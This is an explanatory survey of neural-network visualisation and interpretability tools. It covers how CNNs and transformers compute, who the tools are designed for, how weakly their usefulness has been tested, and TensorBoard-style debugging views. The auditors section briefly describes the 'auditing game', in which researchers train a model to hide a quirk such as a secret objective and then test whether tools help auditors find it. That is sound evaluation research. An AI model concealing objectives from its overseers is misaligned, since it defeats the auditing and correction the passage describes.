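# Neural network visualisation tools for explainability: their users, their purposes and how layer-level methods differ

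## What can be looked at inside a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Networks classify photographs, transcribe speech and, in the form of large language models, write text. Their designers choose the overall arrangement but not the constants, and nobody can tell what a network has learned from a list of several million constants. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of such systems understandable. It has produced visualisation tools, which are programs that display some part of a network on a screen for the engineers who build networks, the people who apply them, or newcomers. It has also produced layer-level methods, which are used to work out what the numbers inside one stage of a network represent or what they contribute to the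 result.

What either can offer depends on what a network contains, which is easiest to learn by following an input all the way through it.

### A photograph in a small classifier

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a web page where learners can inspect a small image classifier while it runs. The classifier, Tiny VGG, is a convolutional neural network, a design used mostly for images. It sorts pictures into ten everyday classes, including espresso, koala, lifeboat and school bus, and gets 70.8% of its validation pictures right.

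Suppose the input is a photograph of a cup of coffee. To the network it is a grid of 64 by 64 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first stage slides a kernel, a grid of three by three numbers, across each colour channel. At every position the computer multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, then adds a constant called the bias:

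$$z_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=1}^{3}\sum_{v=1}^{3} k_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ runs over the colour channels, $k$ contains the kernel's values and $b$ is the bias. The result is a new grid, called a feature map (or activation map), with high values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. Tiny VGG computes ten such maps at this stage, each with its own kernels. A function called ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, then sets every negative value to zero. Pooling follows a second round of convolution and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the map's sides. The network runs this sequence twice, shrinking the maps from 62 pixels a side to 13. Later kernels take the previous stage's maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. In convolutional networks generally, early stages tend to detect edges and later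 ones more complex features such as car headlights.

At the end there are ten maps of 13 by 13. The software lays their 1,690 values out in a single row, and the final stage computes ten weighted sums of them, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

If espresso has the largest $p_k$, the network has classified the picture as espresso.

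This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A *weight* is one of the multipliers in a kernel or in the final sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every picture; Tiny VGG has about 20,000 of them. An *activation* is the number that one unit produces for a given input, such as the value at one position in a feature map, so it changes with the picture. A *layer* is one stage of the computation that turns the previous stage's activations into new ones.

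People use *gradients* both to train a network and to explain its output. A gradient is a list of rates of change, showing how much one quantity would move if each of several others moved slightly. During training, the quantity is the loss, a measure of the network's error, and the others are the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient from the output backwards, and the training program shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the same algorithm can compute how a class score would respond to a change in each pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual form of this sensitivity score, the squared rate of change $R_i = (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, where $f$ is the class score and $x_i$ is one input value. They warn that the score shows what would make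 a picture more or less of a car, not what makes it a car.

### A prompt in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page that teaches how they work, with OpenAI's GPT-2 running live in the browser. The software first splits a prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model works with. The example prompt "Data visualization empowers" becomes the four tokens "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. According to *transformers explained again*, OpenAI built this vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly adding the most common longer strings until it reached a preset size.

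Each token has its own vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds something. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ at one position like this:

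$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. Consider "powers". Taken alone, the token could belong to a sentence about electricity or about government, and only the "em" before it makes it part of a verb. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. Later positions are off limits. The weight that a head gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$ depends on how well query and key match, and the head's output is a weighted mixture of values:

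$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_V h_j$$

The four $W$ matrices are weights in the ordinary sense, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second addition comes from the feedforward block, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix: $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h)$. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each of these steps, a detail that the formulas here leave out.)

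After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the stream once more (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Users of the software can divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In an example by Cho and colleagues, "visualize" has a probability of 73% and "create" 16% at a low temperature. At a high temperature, their probabilities are 22% and 21%. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation.

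*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a standard transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. The stream vectors after layer 10, taken over all positions, therefore hold everything that layer 11 and later layers have to work with. Because the components only add to the stream, the final scores are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as one direct contribution from each attention head, one from each feedforward block and one from the original embedding.

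Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. If the stream represents "this is a verb", it may do so by a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates. Inside a feedforward block, the function $g$ acts on each number separately, which rules out free rotation, and Ferrando and colleagues consider these numbers more likely to be meaningful individually. They reserve the word "neuron" for these and use "unit" or "dimension" for the rest.

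### Five things to display

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys visualisation work and sorts what that work displays into five kinds. The two networks above provide an example of each.

| Kind | In Tiny VGG | In GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational graph | The order of operations, from convolution to softmax | Embedding, repeated layers, unembedding |
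| Learned parameters | The numbers in a kernel | The entries of $W_Q$ or $W_U$ |
| Individual units | One feature map for one photograph, or the gradients there | One feedforward neuron's activation at "powers" |
| Activations as points in a high-dimensional space | The last 1,690 activations, one point per photograph | The stream after a chosen layer, one point per token |
| Aggregates over many inputs | Accuracy, or the activations for all espresso pictures together | The loss over the course of training |

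The graph and the parameters exist before anyone supplies an input. A diagram of Tiny VGG's graph looks the same before training as it does once the network can recognise espresso. Activations exist only for a particular input, so a display of them for a different photograph might give another impression of the network. Aggregates depend less on any single input, but they lose detail. Hohman and colleagues note that a single number such as accuracy hides much of what is interesting about a network, though it quickly shows whether the network is learning at all.

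The fourth kind comes from treating a layer's units together as coordinates, rather than examining each one separately. Each input becomes a point, and similar inputs may lie close together. Because people cannot see 1,690 dimensions, tools reduce them to two or three, and the resulting picture depends on the reduction algorithm as well as on the network.

The survey dates from a time when most such work concerned convolutional networks and images, but its scheme fits transformers well enough. The scheme has no obvious place for the results of experiments on the network, such as the change in output after someone overwrites an activation, which can only be found by comparing two runs.

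### Tools, methods and libraries

A *method* is a procedure that yields a result, such as the squared gradient for each pixel. A *tool* is software with a display, usually interactive. A *library* is code that programmers call to run methods, and it doesn't have to display anything. People often mix up the three terms, partly because the same developers often make more than one of them. For example, Google's TensorBoard, a tool, comes with TensorFlow, a library for building networks. *CNN Explainer* is a tool that uses two libraries, TensorFlow.js to compute the activations and D3.js to draw them.

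One tool may run several methods. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser interface with a grid of cells, one for each layer and token position of a language model. Each cell uses a method called the logit lens to show the vocabulary tokens closest to the stream at that point. When the user drags a cell from one prompt onto another, the tool runs a second method, activation patching, which replaces the vector in one run with the vector from the other. In the paper's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but predicts "Paris" after the user drags in the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" in a second prompt. Researchers can do the same with the libraries TransformerLens and NNsight, but they need to know how language models are implemented in code.

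The distinction between methods and tools helps to locate the fault when something looks wrong. If a method gives unreliable results, every tool that displays them will be unreliable too, however well designed it is. A misleading colour scale is a fault in the tool, so a researcher who runs the same method from a library will not have that problem.

### Interpretation and explanation

People who make these tools often promise interpretability, but Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word had no agreed technical meaning. Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpretation from explanation. An *interpretation* maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of", such as pictures or text, but not an abstract vector space. An image synthesised to maximise Tiny VGG's espresso score would be an interpretation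 of the class "espresso". An *explanation* is the set of features in a human-readable domain that contributed to one decision about one example, such as a heatmap of the pixels that led a network to classify a photograph as "boat".

By this standard, a layer's activations are not readable until a method translates them into labels, words or images, and the translation can be wrong. The definitions are also limited, because Montavon and colleagues say they want a functional understanding of what a network does from the outside and leave its inner workings aside. This aim suits heatmaps better than layer-level methods, many of which are meant to reveal those inner workings.

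Lipton makes a similar distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model and may account for a prediction without showing the mechanism behind it. His everyday example is people, who explain their decisions without knowing what their brains did. He also cites a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another, trained on commentary by human players, generates explanations for them. Those explanations may sound plausible without giving the actual reasons for the moves.

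The same gap exists in the coffee example. A heatmap that highlights the cup doesn't show whether the network responds to the round rim, the dark liquid or the saucer. But seeing the mechanism doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *CNN Explainer* shows every step Tiny VGG takes to reach its answer, which involves more than five million multiplications for one small photograph. Someone who checked them all might still be unable to say why these particular kernels distinguish an espresso from an orange.

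## Who are the tools made for?

A display of every multiplication in Tiny VGG suits a student who wants to know what convolution is, but it is little use to an engineer whose network has stopped improving halfway through training, or to a doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis. Several surveys therefore sort visualisation tools by intended user, but they disagree about how to group the users.

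### Groups and purposes

Hohman and colleagues divide users into three groups, ordered by how much they know about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. Model developers, or model builders, design, train and deploy networks for a living and want detailed control over technical settings. Model users may have a technical background but are new to neural networks. They apply well-known designs to problems in their own field, train small networks, or download networks that others have trained. Some are artists who make work with these models. Non-experts typically know nothing about deep learning. Most tools for them are educational, although the group also includes people who simply own a device that uses AI and may not want to learn how it works.

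The survey also lists four purposes. The most common is interpretability, which here means understanding how a model reaches decisions and what it has learned. The second is debugging and improving a model. The third is comparing models, which is separate from debugging because the candidates may all work well and the developer only has to pick one, for example by avoiding a network that has memorised its training data. The last is teaching. The user groups match these purposes only loosely. Hohman and colleagues call the groups "non-mutually exclusive" and note that a developer may use a teaching tool to improve their intuition.

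Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) divide users differently. Their tool, *LSTMVis*, is for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector forward from step to step. After meeting with a language-processing group and a computational biology group, they distinguished three roles. Architects develop new kinds of network. Trainers apply a known kind to a field they know well, as a bioinformatician might. End users run finished networks on new data and mainly want to explain the results and find the fault when something goes wrong.

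*A user-based taxonomy for deep learning visualization* (Yu and Shi, 2018) divides users into four groups: beginners, practitioners, developers and experts. It also lists four goals: teaching, assessing architectures, debugging and improving models, and visual explanation. The order of the lists suggests that each goal matches one group, which would make explanation mainly a need of experts. Hohman and colleagues see a wider audience for explanation. One of their examples is explaining a brain-scan model's decisions to medical specialists, who may know nothing about deep learning.

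*explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) adopts Hohman and colleagues' categories of developers and users and adds "model novices", who want to learn about machine learning and perhaps apply it. It does not consider consumers of AI products separately, so the owner of a smart speaker, whom Hohman and colleagues class as a non-expert, does not clearly fit any of its groups.

Papers use the term "end users" for different groups. Strobelt and colleagues included data scientists and product engineers. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) adopt the same three roles in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, a survey of 67 systems, but their end users have little or no deep learning knowledge and include clinicians and the general public. Papers also differ on who LSTMVis is for. Strobelt and colleagues designed it for architects and added trainers after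 feedback on a prototype, Hohman and colleagues discuss it under model users, and La Rosa and colleagues list it among the tools for trainers.

This is partly because La Rosa and colleagues assign each system in their survey to the least expert group that could use and fully understand it. If a paper names its intended users, they choose the least expert of those; otherwise they judge from the participants in the evaluation or from the general description. They classify 27 systems as tools for architects, 30 for trainers and 10 for end users. The survey excludes educational systems, so the end-user count does not measure how many tools exist for newcomers.

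Researchers also disagree about who counts as a newcomer. Lincroft and colleagues treat Transformer Explainer as a tool for non-experts and gave it to 29 of them in a study. *AnimatedLLM* (2026), which presents animations of language models for lay users, places Transformer Explainer among tools for "researchers or more knowledgeable audiences" and describes lay users as relying on blog posts and videos instead.

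### One person, several groups

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) think the user categories themselves are the problem. They distinguish schemes that classify people by expertise, such as those of Hohman and of Yu and Shi, from schemes that classify them by role, such as builder, "breaker" or consumer of a model.

In a hospital, for example, a doctor and a patient are both consumers of a decision tool's output, but the doctor has to reconcile a recommendation with clinical judgement and justify it, while the patient needs some confidence in it and may have to explain it to relatives. Classifying users by role also ties their needs to their expertise without good reason. An auditor might want to examine single predictions as closely as the model's creator does, but with far less knowledge of machine learning.

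A scale from novice to expert ignores the knowledge people bring from other experience. Suresh and colleagues cite a study of medical practitioners who asked for an "AI primer" but already understood, from other clinical technology, that a model's output would not be perfect, and could propose test cases for it. Someone may also change roles, or need different explanations in the same role after a year of working with the model.

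Suresh and colleagues propose describing users' knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience and values), and each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data or the wider social setting. Needs range from long-term goals, through shorter-term objectives, to immediate tasks. They applied the scheme to 58 papers on interpretability and could describe the users in all of them. The scheme is too detailed for a catalogue of tools, where a rough three-way division is good enough, but that division is a poor guide to whether a tool will help a particular person.

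Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. Ten of them had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual display for the method they were trying out. Ten participants completed the exercise, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in a language model, using their own prompts. Several then asked for a way to test whether the model really used what the display had shown them. The older surveys have no category for users like these, who are new to the field but have a researcher's purpose.

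### Researchers and auditors

Language models have added two groups of users. Interpretability researchers often study models that other people trained, and may have no plans to improve or deploy them. Many work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), AI safety motivates many of these studies, because researchers hope understanding a model's inner workings will help them detect and control critical behaviour.

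Lincroft and colleagues observe that the existing tools for such work are designed for users with technical knowledge. Some developers have tried to reduce the knowledge or skill a user needs. *InTraVisTo* (2025) describes a tool that lets researchers and practitioners inspect and manipulate a language model without programming. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a system for finding, interpreting and checking the features of sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Programming and understanding features are separate skills, since a person may know exactly what a feature is but be unable to write the code to extract one.

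Auditors look for faults, biases or hidden behaviour in a model, and their work offers an unusually direct test of whether a tool is useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this test, the "auditing game". In its most common form, experimenters train a model on a narrow set of examples until it has a quirk that it hides, such as a secret objective. They then measure how much a tool helps an auditor, either a person or an AI system, uncover the quirk. The results can depend heavily on how the experimenters implanted the quirk, and nobody knows whether tools that help in the game also help find behaviour that arises naturally.

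Practitioners in companies also audit products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that they have used toolkits much more since 2023, often for this purpose. Some also rework the output of LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, to show what matters most to their own stakeholders. In such cases the tool serves both the practitioner who operates it and the stakeholder who reads the explanation.

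Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, looked at the newer interfaces from a different angle, asking what a person can do with a model's internals. They used General Morphological Analysis, a technique that divides a field into a few dimensions, each with a short list of values, and then considers every combination. To find the dimensions, they collected methods from surveys of mechanistic interpretability published between 2024 and 2026 and grouped them into families. They kept the families that the literature had put to some use beyond explaining or describing a model, and clustered what remained. This gave them four dimensions:

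- Interaction, or what the person does: inspect, steer (push the model's behaviour in some direction by changing its representations) or edit.
- Target, or which part of the model the person reaches: activations, components such as attention heads, circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one behaviour) or parameters.
- Referent, or what that part supposedly represents: a concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour.
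- Purpose: mechanistic understanding, sensemaking (using what the model has learned to understand something else), decision support, auditing or control.

Multiplying the values gives $3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 5 = 240$ combinations. Huang and colleagues rule out steering through parameters, which removes 20. They then place eleven existing interfaces in the space. Eight of these work on activations and none on parameters.

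They conclude that most interfaces serve expert auditors and few support lay users. Their table of eleven interfaces supports the second claim better than the first. Only three are for lay users: TalkTuner, which shows people what a chatbot has inferred about their demographic attributes and lets them change it, and two versions of Neural Transparency, which displays the personality traits a custom chatbot is likely to express. The other eight are for experts, but the table lists auditing as a purpose for only two of them. The rest are for sensemaking, mechanistic understanding or control. The eleven are also only examples, chosen without a stated sampling rule, and don't include PatchLens or any of the teaching tools.

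La Rosa and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an older and larger set, in which all ten systems for end users rely on scores for input features and none uses methods that link concepts to neurons or layers. One reason may be a lack of demand. Huang and colleagues cite research in which lay users generally preferred signs of a model's confidence to an account of its internals, because they wanted to know how much to trust it and how to control their interactions with it.

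### Who takes part in the testing?

A label such as "for domain experts" needs to be tested on the people it names. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined how often such testing happens. They collected 414 papers on visualisation for machine learning, filtered them to 76 and closely read 52, including those on LSTMVis, ActiVis and CNN Explainer.

In about 77% of the papers, the researchers asked experts what the tool should do. Of these papers, 26 drew on machine learning experts, five on domain experts and two on data analysts. Only five brought machine learning experts and domain experts together. The groups ranged from 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the authors were the experts. Several teams asked the same people to help design a tool and later to evaluate it. Few papers gave details of how the experts were recruited or what they knew. One paper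 described a hypothetical user "not conversant with complex modeling techniques" whose task required interpreting residuals and parameter weights.

All 52 papers supported their tool with case studies, in which an expert or an imagined analyst uses it and notices something. About two thirds added users' opinions, but only eight measured how well people performed with the tool. Twenty-seven papers reported that somebody had acted on an insight, for instance by relabelling training data or removing a layer. Nineteen described or measured what an action did to the model, so more than 60% of the papers gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved the model.

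Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help at least once. To show that the tool helps on average, researchers would have to study many cases and compare them with what the same experts achieve without the tool. Familiar test data make the problem worse. Many papers used standard image collections such as ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and some presented it as a success that their tool revealed patterns already known from earlier work. An engineer with an unfamiliar dataset and a different network can't count on the same benefit. Subramonyam and Hullman object to the general conclusions that papers often draw from small exploratory studies, not to the studies themselves.

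Their selection criteria explain some of the pattern. They included only tools meant to help people change part of a machine learning system and left out work on trust and fairness, which probably reduced the number of domain experts. But La Rosa and colleagues used different criteria and found equally thin evidence. Only five of their 67 systems had a quantitative user study, and 24 had only a scenario that their makers worked through. Spinner and colleagues tested explAIner on an unusually wide range of users, from novices to developers, but their sample of nine was typically small.

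### Sixteen tools

For most tools, then, the intended user is a statement of the makers' aims or a surveyor's judgement, and few experiments have confirmed it.

| Tool | Intended user | Purpose | What it displays | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorBoard | Model builders | Debugging, comparing models | Computational graph, measures of training progress | Hohman and colleagues |
| DeepEyes | Model builders | Debugging | Layers and filters during training | Hohman and colleagues |
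| explAIner | Model builders and users, also novices | Interpretability, debugging | Computational graph, performance, attributions | Spinner and colleagues |
| LSTMVis | Architects and trainers | Interpretability | Activations of a recurrent network along a text | Strobelt and colleagues |
| ActiVis | Engineers and data scientists at Facebook | Interpretability | Activations for single inputs and for groups of inputs | Hohman and colleagues |
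| Embedding Projector | Model users | Interpretability | Embeddings as points in space | Hohman and colleagues |
| TensorFlow Playground | Newcomers | Teaching | A small network that the user trains | Hohman and colleagues |
| CNN Explainer | Newcomers | Teaching | Feature maps and operations of Tiny VGG | Wang and colleagues |
| Transformer Explainer | Newcomers (disputed) | Teaching | GPT-2's architecture, attention and output probabilities | Lincroft and colleagues |
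| LLM Visualization | Newcomers (disputed) | Teaching | Every matrix multiplication in a very small GPT | Lincroft and colleagues |
| AnimatedLLM | Newcomers | Teaching | Recorded runs of several language models | Lincroft and colleagues |
| PatchLens | Newcomers | Teaching, interpretability | Residual stream as tokens, effect of replacing an activation | Lincroft and colleagues |
| InTraVisTo | Researchers and practitioners | Interpretability | A language model's internals as it generates text | *InTraVisTo* |
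| ConceptViz | Interpretability researchers | Sensemaking | Sparse autoencoder features | *ConceptViz* |
| Circuit Tracer | Auditors and safety researchers | Mechanistic understanding | A circuit as a graph, effect of editing it | Huang and colleagues |
| TalkTuner | Lay users of chatbots | Control, auditing | What the model has inferred about the user | Huang and colleagues |

The tools for every group use activations and differ mostly in how they display them. LSTMVis plots them as lines above a text, PatchLens turns them into words, and TalkTuner turns them into a profile of the person typing.

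## What do tools for model builders show?

Model builders have usually chosen the network's design and training data. They still need to know whether the program has built the network they intended, whether training is working and, if it isn't, which part is causing the problem. TensorBoard, the companion program to Google's TensorFlow library, has a panel for each of these questions, and several later tools try to add something it lacks.

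TensorBoard works from a log file. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the builder adds "summary" operations to the training program, which runs them every so often and writes the results to the file. TensorBoard updates its charts as new records arrive. To see a quantity they didn't log, the builder has to train the model again. The main kinds of record are single numbers, histograms and images, such as a picture of a layer's filters. TensorFlow's *TensorBoard* page also lists text, audio, timing data and a display of embeddings as points in space (the Embedding Projector).

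### Metric curves

The Scalars panel plots one number, usually the loss or the accuracy, against training time. TensorFlow's *Get started with TensorBoard* describes a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, with 10,000 others held back for validation. The network makes five passes, called epochs, through the training images.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
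|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.102 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.079 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 97.8% |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 98.2% |

Both losses fell in every epoch, so the network was still improving when the run ended. If the validation loss had started to rise while the training loss kept falling, the builder would have suspected overfitting, meaning that the network was learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Validation accuracy may not show this at first, because it only counts right answers, while the loss also depends on how confident the wrong ones are. One flat step isn't a reason to stop a run, since the validation loss barely moved in the fourth epoch but fell again in the fifth.

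A curve that stays flat is harder to interpret. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, may be too low. The labels may be wrong, or the early layers may be getting almost no signal from the loss. Any of these can produce the same flat line, so the builder has to look at individual layers.

### Histograms and a vanishing gradient

The Histograms panel shows the distribution of values in an array, such as one layer's weights, with one slice for each logged moment in training. The first layer of the digit network has 784 × 512 = 401,408 weights, which the panel reduces to a single outline per slice. The builder checks that the outline changes plausibly over time.

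A classic fault that histograms can reveal is the vanishing gradient. It affects deep networks whose units use the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(z)\bigr)\le 0.25$$

The slope $\sigma'$ reaches 0.25 only at $z=0$ and is smaller everywhere else. Take a network of ten layers with one unit each, where layer $\ell$ computes $z_\ell = w_\ell a_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$ and outputs $a_\ell=\sigma(z_\ell)$, starting from an input $a_0 = x$. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for the first layer's weight as a product:

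$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{10}}\left(\prod_{\ell=2}^{10} w_\ell\,\sigma'(z_\ell)\right)\sigma'(z_1)\,x$$

If every weight is 1 and $x$ is between 0 and 1, the ten slopes scale the first layer's gradient by at most $0.25^{10}$, or about 0.00000095. The formula for the last layer's weight has only one slope, so its factor can be as large as 0.25, which is 262,144 times the first layer's maximum. These are best-case figures, since the slope at $z=2$ is only about 0.105, and ten such slopes multiply to roughly 0.00000000016.

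The gradient histogram for the last layer has a visible spread. The histograms are narrower for each earlier layer, and those for the first few layers are spikes at zero. The weight histograms for those first few layers look the same from slice to slice. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a_{10}$ equal to 1, the first weight would change by less than 0.001 in ten thousand steps. The loss may still fall for a while, because the last layers can learn to make some use of the output of the nearly untrained early layers.

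Gradients also shrink when training has succeeded, so the builder should rule this out before changing anything. In that case, they shrink in all layers and the loss is low. The builder should also check the numbers on the axis, because if the display fits each chart to its own data, a spread of one millionth can fill the panel and look healthy.

The usual first change is to replace the sigmoid with ReLU, which has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, so ten active units with weights of 1 pass the gradient back at full size. But ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs, and a unit whose input is negative for every example stops learning. Another option is to add each layer's input to its output, as transformers do with the residual stream. Each factor in the product then becomes $1 + w_\ell\sigma'(z_\ell)$, which lies between 1 and 1.25 in this example, and ten of them multiply to something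 between 1 and 9.3. Using larger weights is less reliable. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also tend to push $z$ away from zero, which makes the slope smaller. Real layers have many units, and the gradient sums over all the paths between them, so these exact figures don't apply, but every path has a product of this kind.

TensorBoard does not offer this diagnosis by default. Histograms are off until the builder turns them on. The standard add-on for Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, logs histograms of weights but has no setting for gradients, according to Keras' *TensorBoard* page. On a personal web page, *TensorBoard for Grads and Individual Weights*, one user extends the add-on to calculate gradients on test data after an epoch and log those too. Builders who write their own training loop already have the gradients and only need to log them.

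A histogram also discards the position of every number. Randomly shuffling the digit network's 401,408 first-layer weights would leave the histogram unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop recognising digits. The panel is good for finding a layer that has stopped learning, but it can't show what a healthy layer has learned.

### From 36,000 nodes to a readable diagram

TensorFlow represents a network as a dataflow graph, in which nodes are operations and edges are the arrays of numbers passed between them. For the formula $WX+B$, one node multiplies and another adds. Other nodes handle tasks such as setting initial values, logging and saving. Abadi and colleagues report that the graph for training a network similar to Google's Inception image classifier has more than 36,000 nodes. Even TensorFlow's beginner example becomes a tangle in standard graph-drawing software.

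Researchers at Google had been sketching their networks by hand, with one box for a convolutional stage and another for the final classifier. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, set out to produce a similar diagram automatically. Their slides explain the method, which changes the graph before drawing it.

The software first removes constants and logging operations from the main layout. Each of these connects to only one other operation, so removing it doesn't alter any path between the remaining nodes.

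Next, it groups nodes by name. Programmers can give operations names that work like file paths, and many were already doing so for other kinds of debugging. *TensorBoard*, an older user guide, gives the example of three operations named "hidden/alpha", "hidden/weights" and "hidden/biases". The software collapses them into one box labelled "hidden", which the user can open with a double click. At first, the user sees only the outermost boxes.

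The software then merges all the edges between two groups into one. This reduces crossings and lets the program lay out each group separately, so the rest of the diagram stays stable when the user opens a box.

Parts of the diagram are still tangled because operations that save the network's state or compute gradients connect to almost every layer. The software finds nodes at the end of the graph with very many incoming edges, and nodes at the start with very many outgoing ones, and moves them to a separate area on the right. A small icon beside each affected layer replaces the long line. If a node like "save" has many connections, the display lists the first five and shortens the rest to something like "12 more". Users can move any node back into the main diagram.

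The software gives boxes with the same internal structure the same colour and stacks numbered sequences of identical parts. A builder who meant to create two identical convolutional layers can quickly see whether they match. Other colour schemes show which processor runs each part, or how much time and memory the part uses.

The software groups operations by the names the programmer gave them, so an operation with a misleading name appears in the wrong box, although its connections are still correct. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues found that many users kept renaming nodes until the picture matched their idea of the network, especially before sharing it. This makes the diagram a good way to communicate a design. It also helps users check their code, because an unexpected edge between two boxes stands out. One user wrote that "it's good to verify that we got what we intended".

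That comment is typical of the evidence for the graph view, which came from a questionnaire for Google employees, mailing-list conversations and online articles. Users generally found the tool helpful for understanding, debugging and sharing their models. These sources can't establish how many faults the diagram helps people find that they would otherwise have missed. In a student presentation on the paper, *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, Thorhallsson calls the diagrams "infinitely better than sketches" but complains that it can be hard to see quickly how data flows. He also wants a way to compare two graphs.

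Hohman and colleagues credit TensorBoard with making it standard to draw nodes for operations but not for data. They also mention DGMTracker, whose nodes each include a snapshot of the activations flowing through them.

### Viewers for saved models

Netron and Google's Model Explorer draw the structure of a saved model. They need no training log, and they suit people who have received a model from a colleague or are preparing one for use. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, contrast Netron with TensorBoard, which draws TensorFlow models down to single operations. Netron opens files from various libraries and draws a more abstract graph, with layers as its nodes. For Tiny VGG, it would show a short chain of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps. TensorBoard has a similar view for Keras models, called the conceptual graph, which TensorFlow recommends for checking a saved model's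 structure before reusing it.

Large networks are a problem for older viewing tools. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2022), some of them at Huawei, judged TensorBoard and a similar tool, VisualDL, too inefficient for large graphs and complex modern networks. Google released Model Explorer two years later. Li and Jin (2024) write that it specialises in large graphs and, like TensorBoard, arranges them in nested layers that users can open and close. According to its PyPI page, it draws graphs with the graphics processor, can overlay extra data on the nodes and reads several formats, including exported PyTorch models.

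Wright and Yang (2024) recommend *Model Explorer* especially to developers who are adapting models for edge devices such as phones. These developers often have to convert a model to another format or quantise it, which means storing its numbers with less precision. Either step can introduce errors, so Google includes a side-by-side view for comparing the graphs before and after conversion. This is close to the comparison that Thorhallsson had wanted in TensorBoard.

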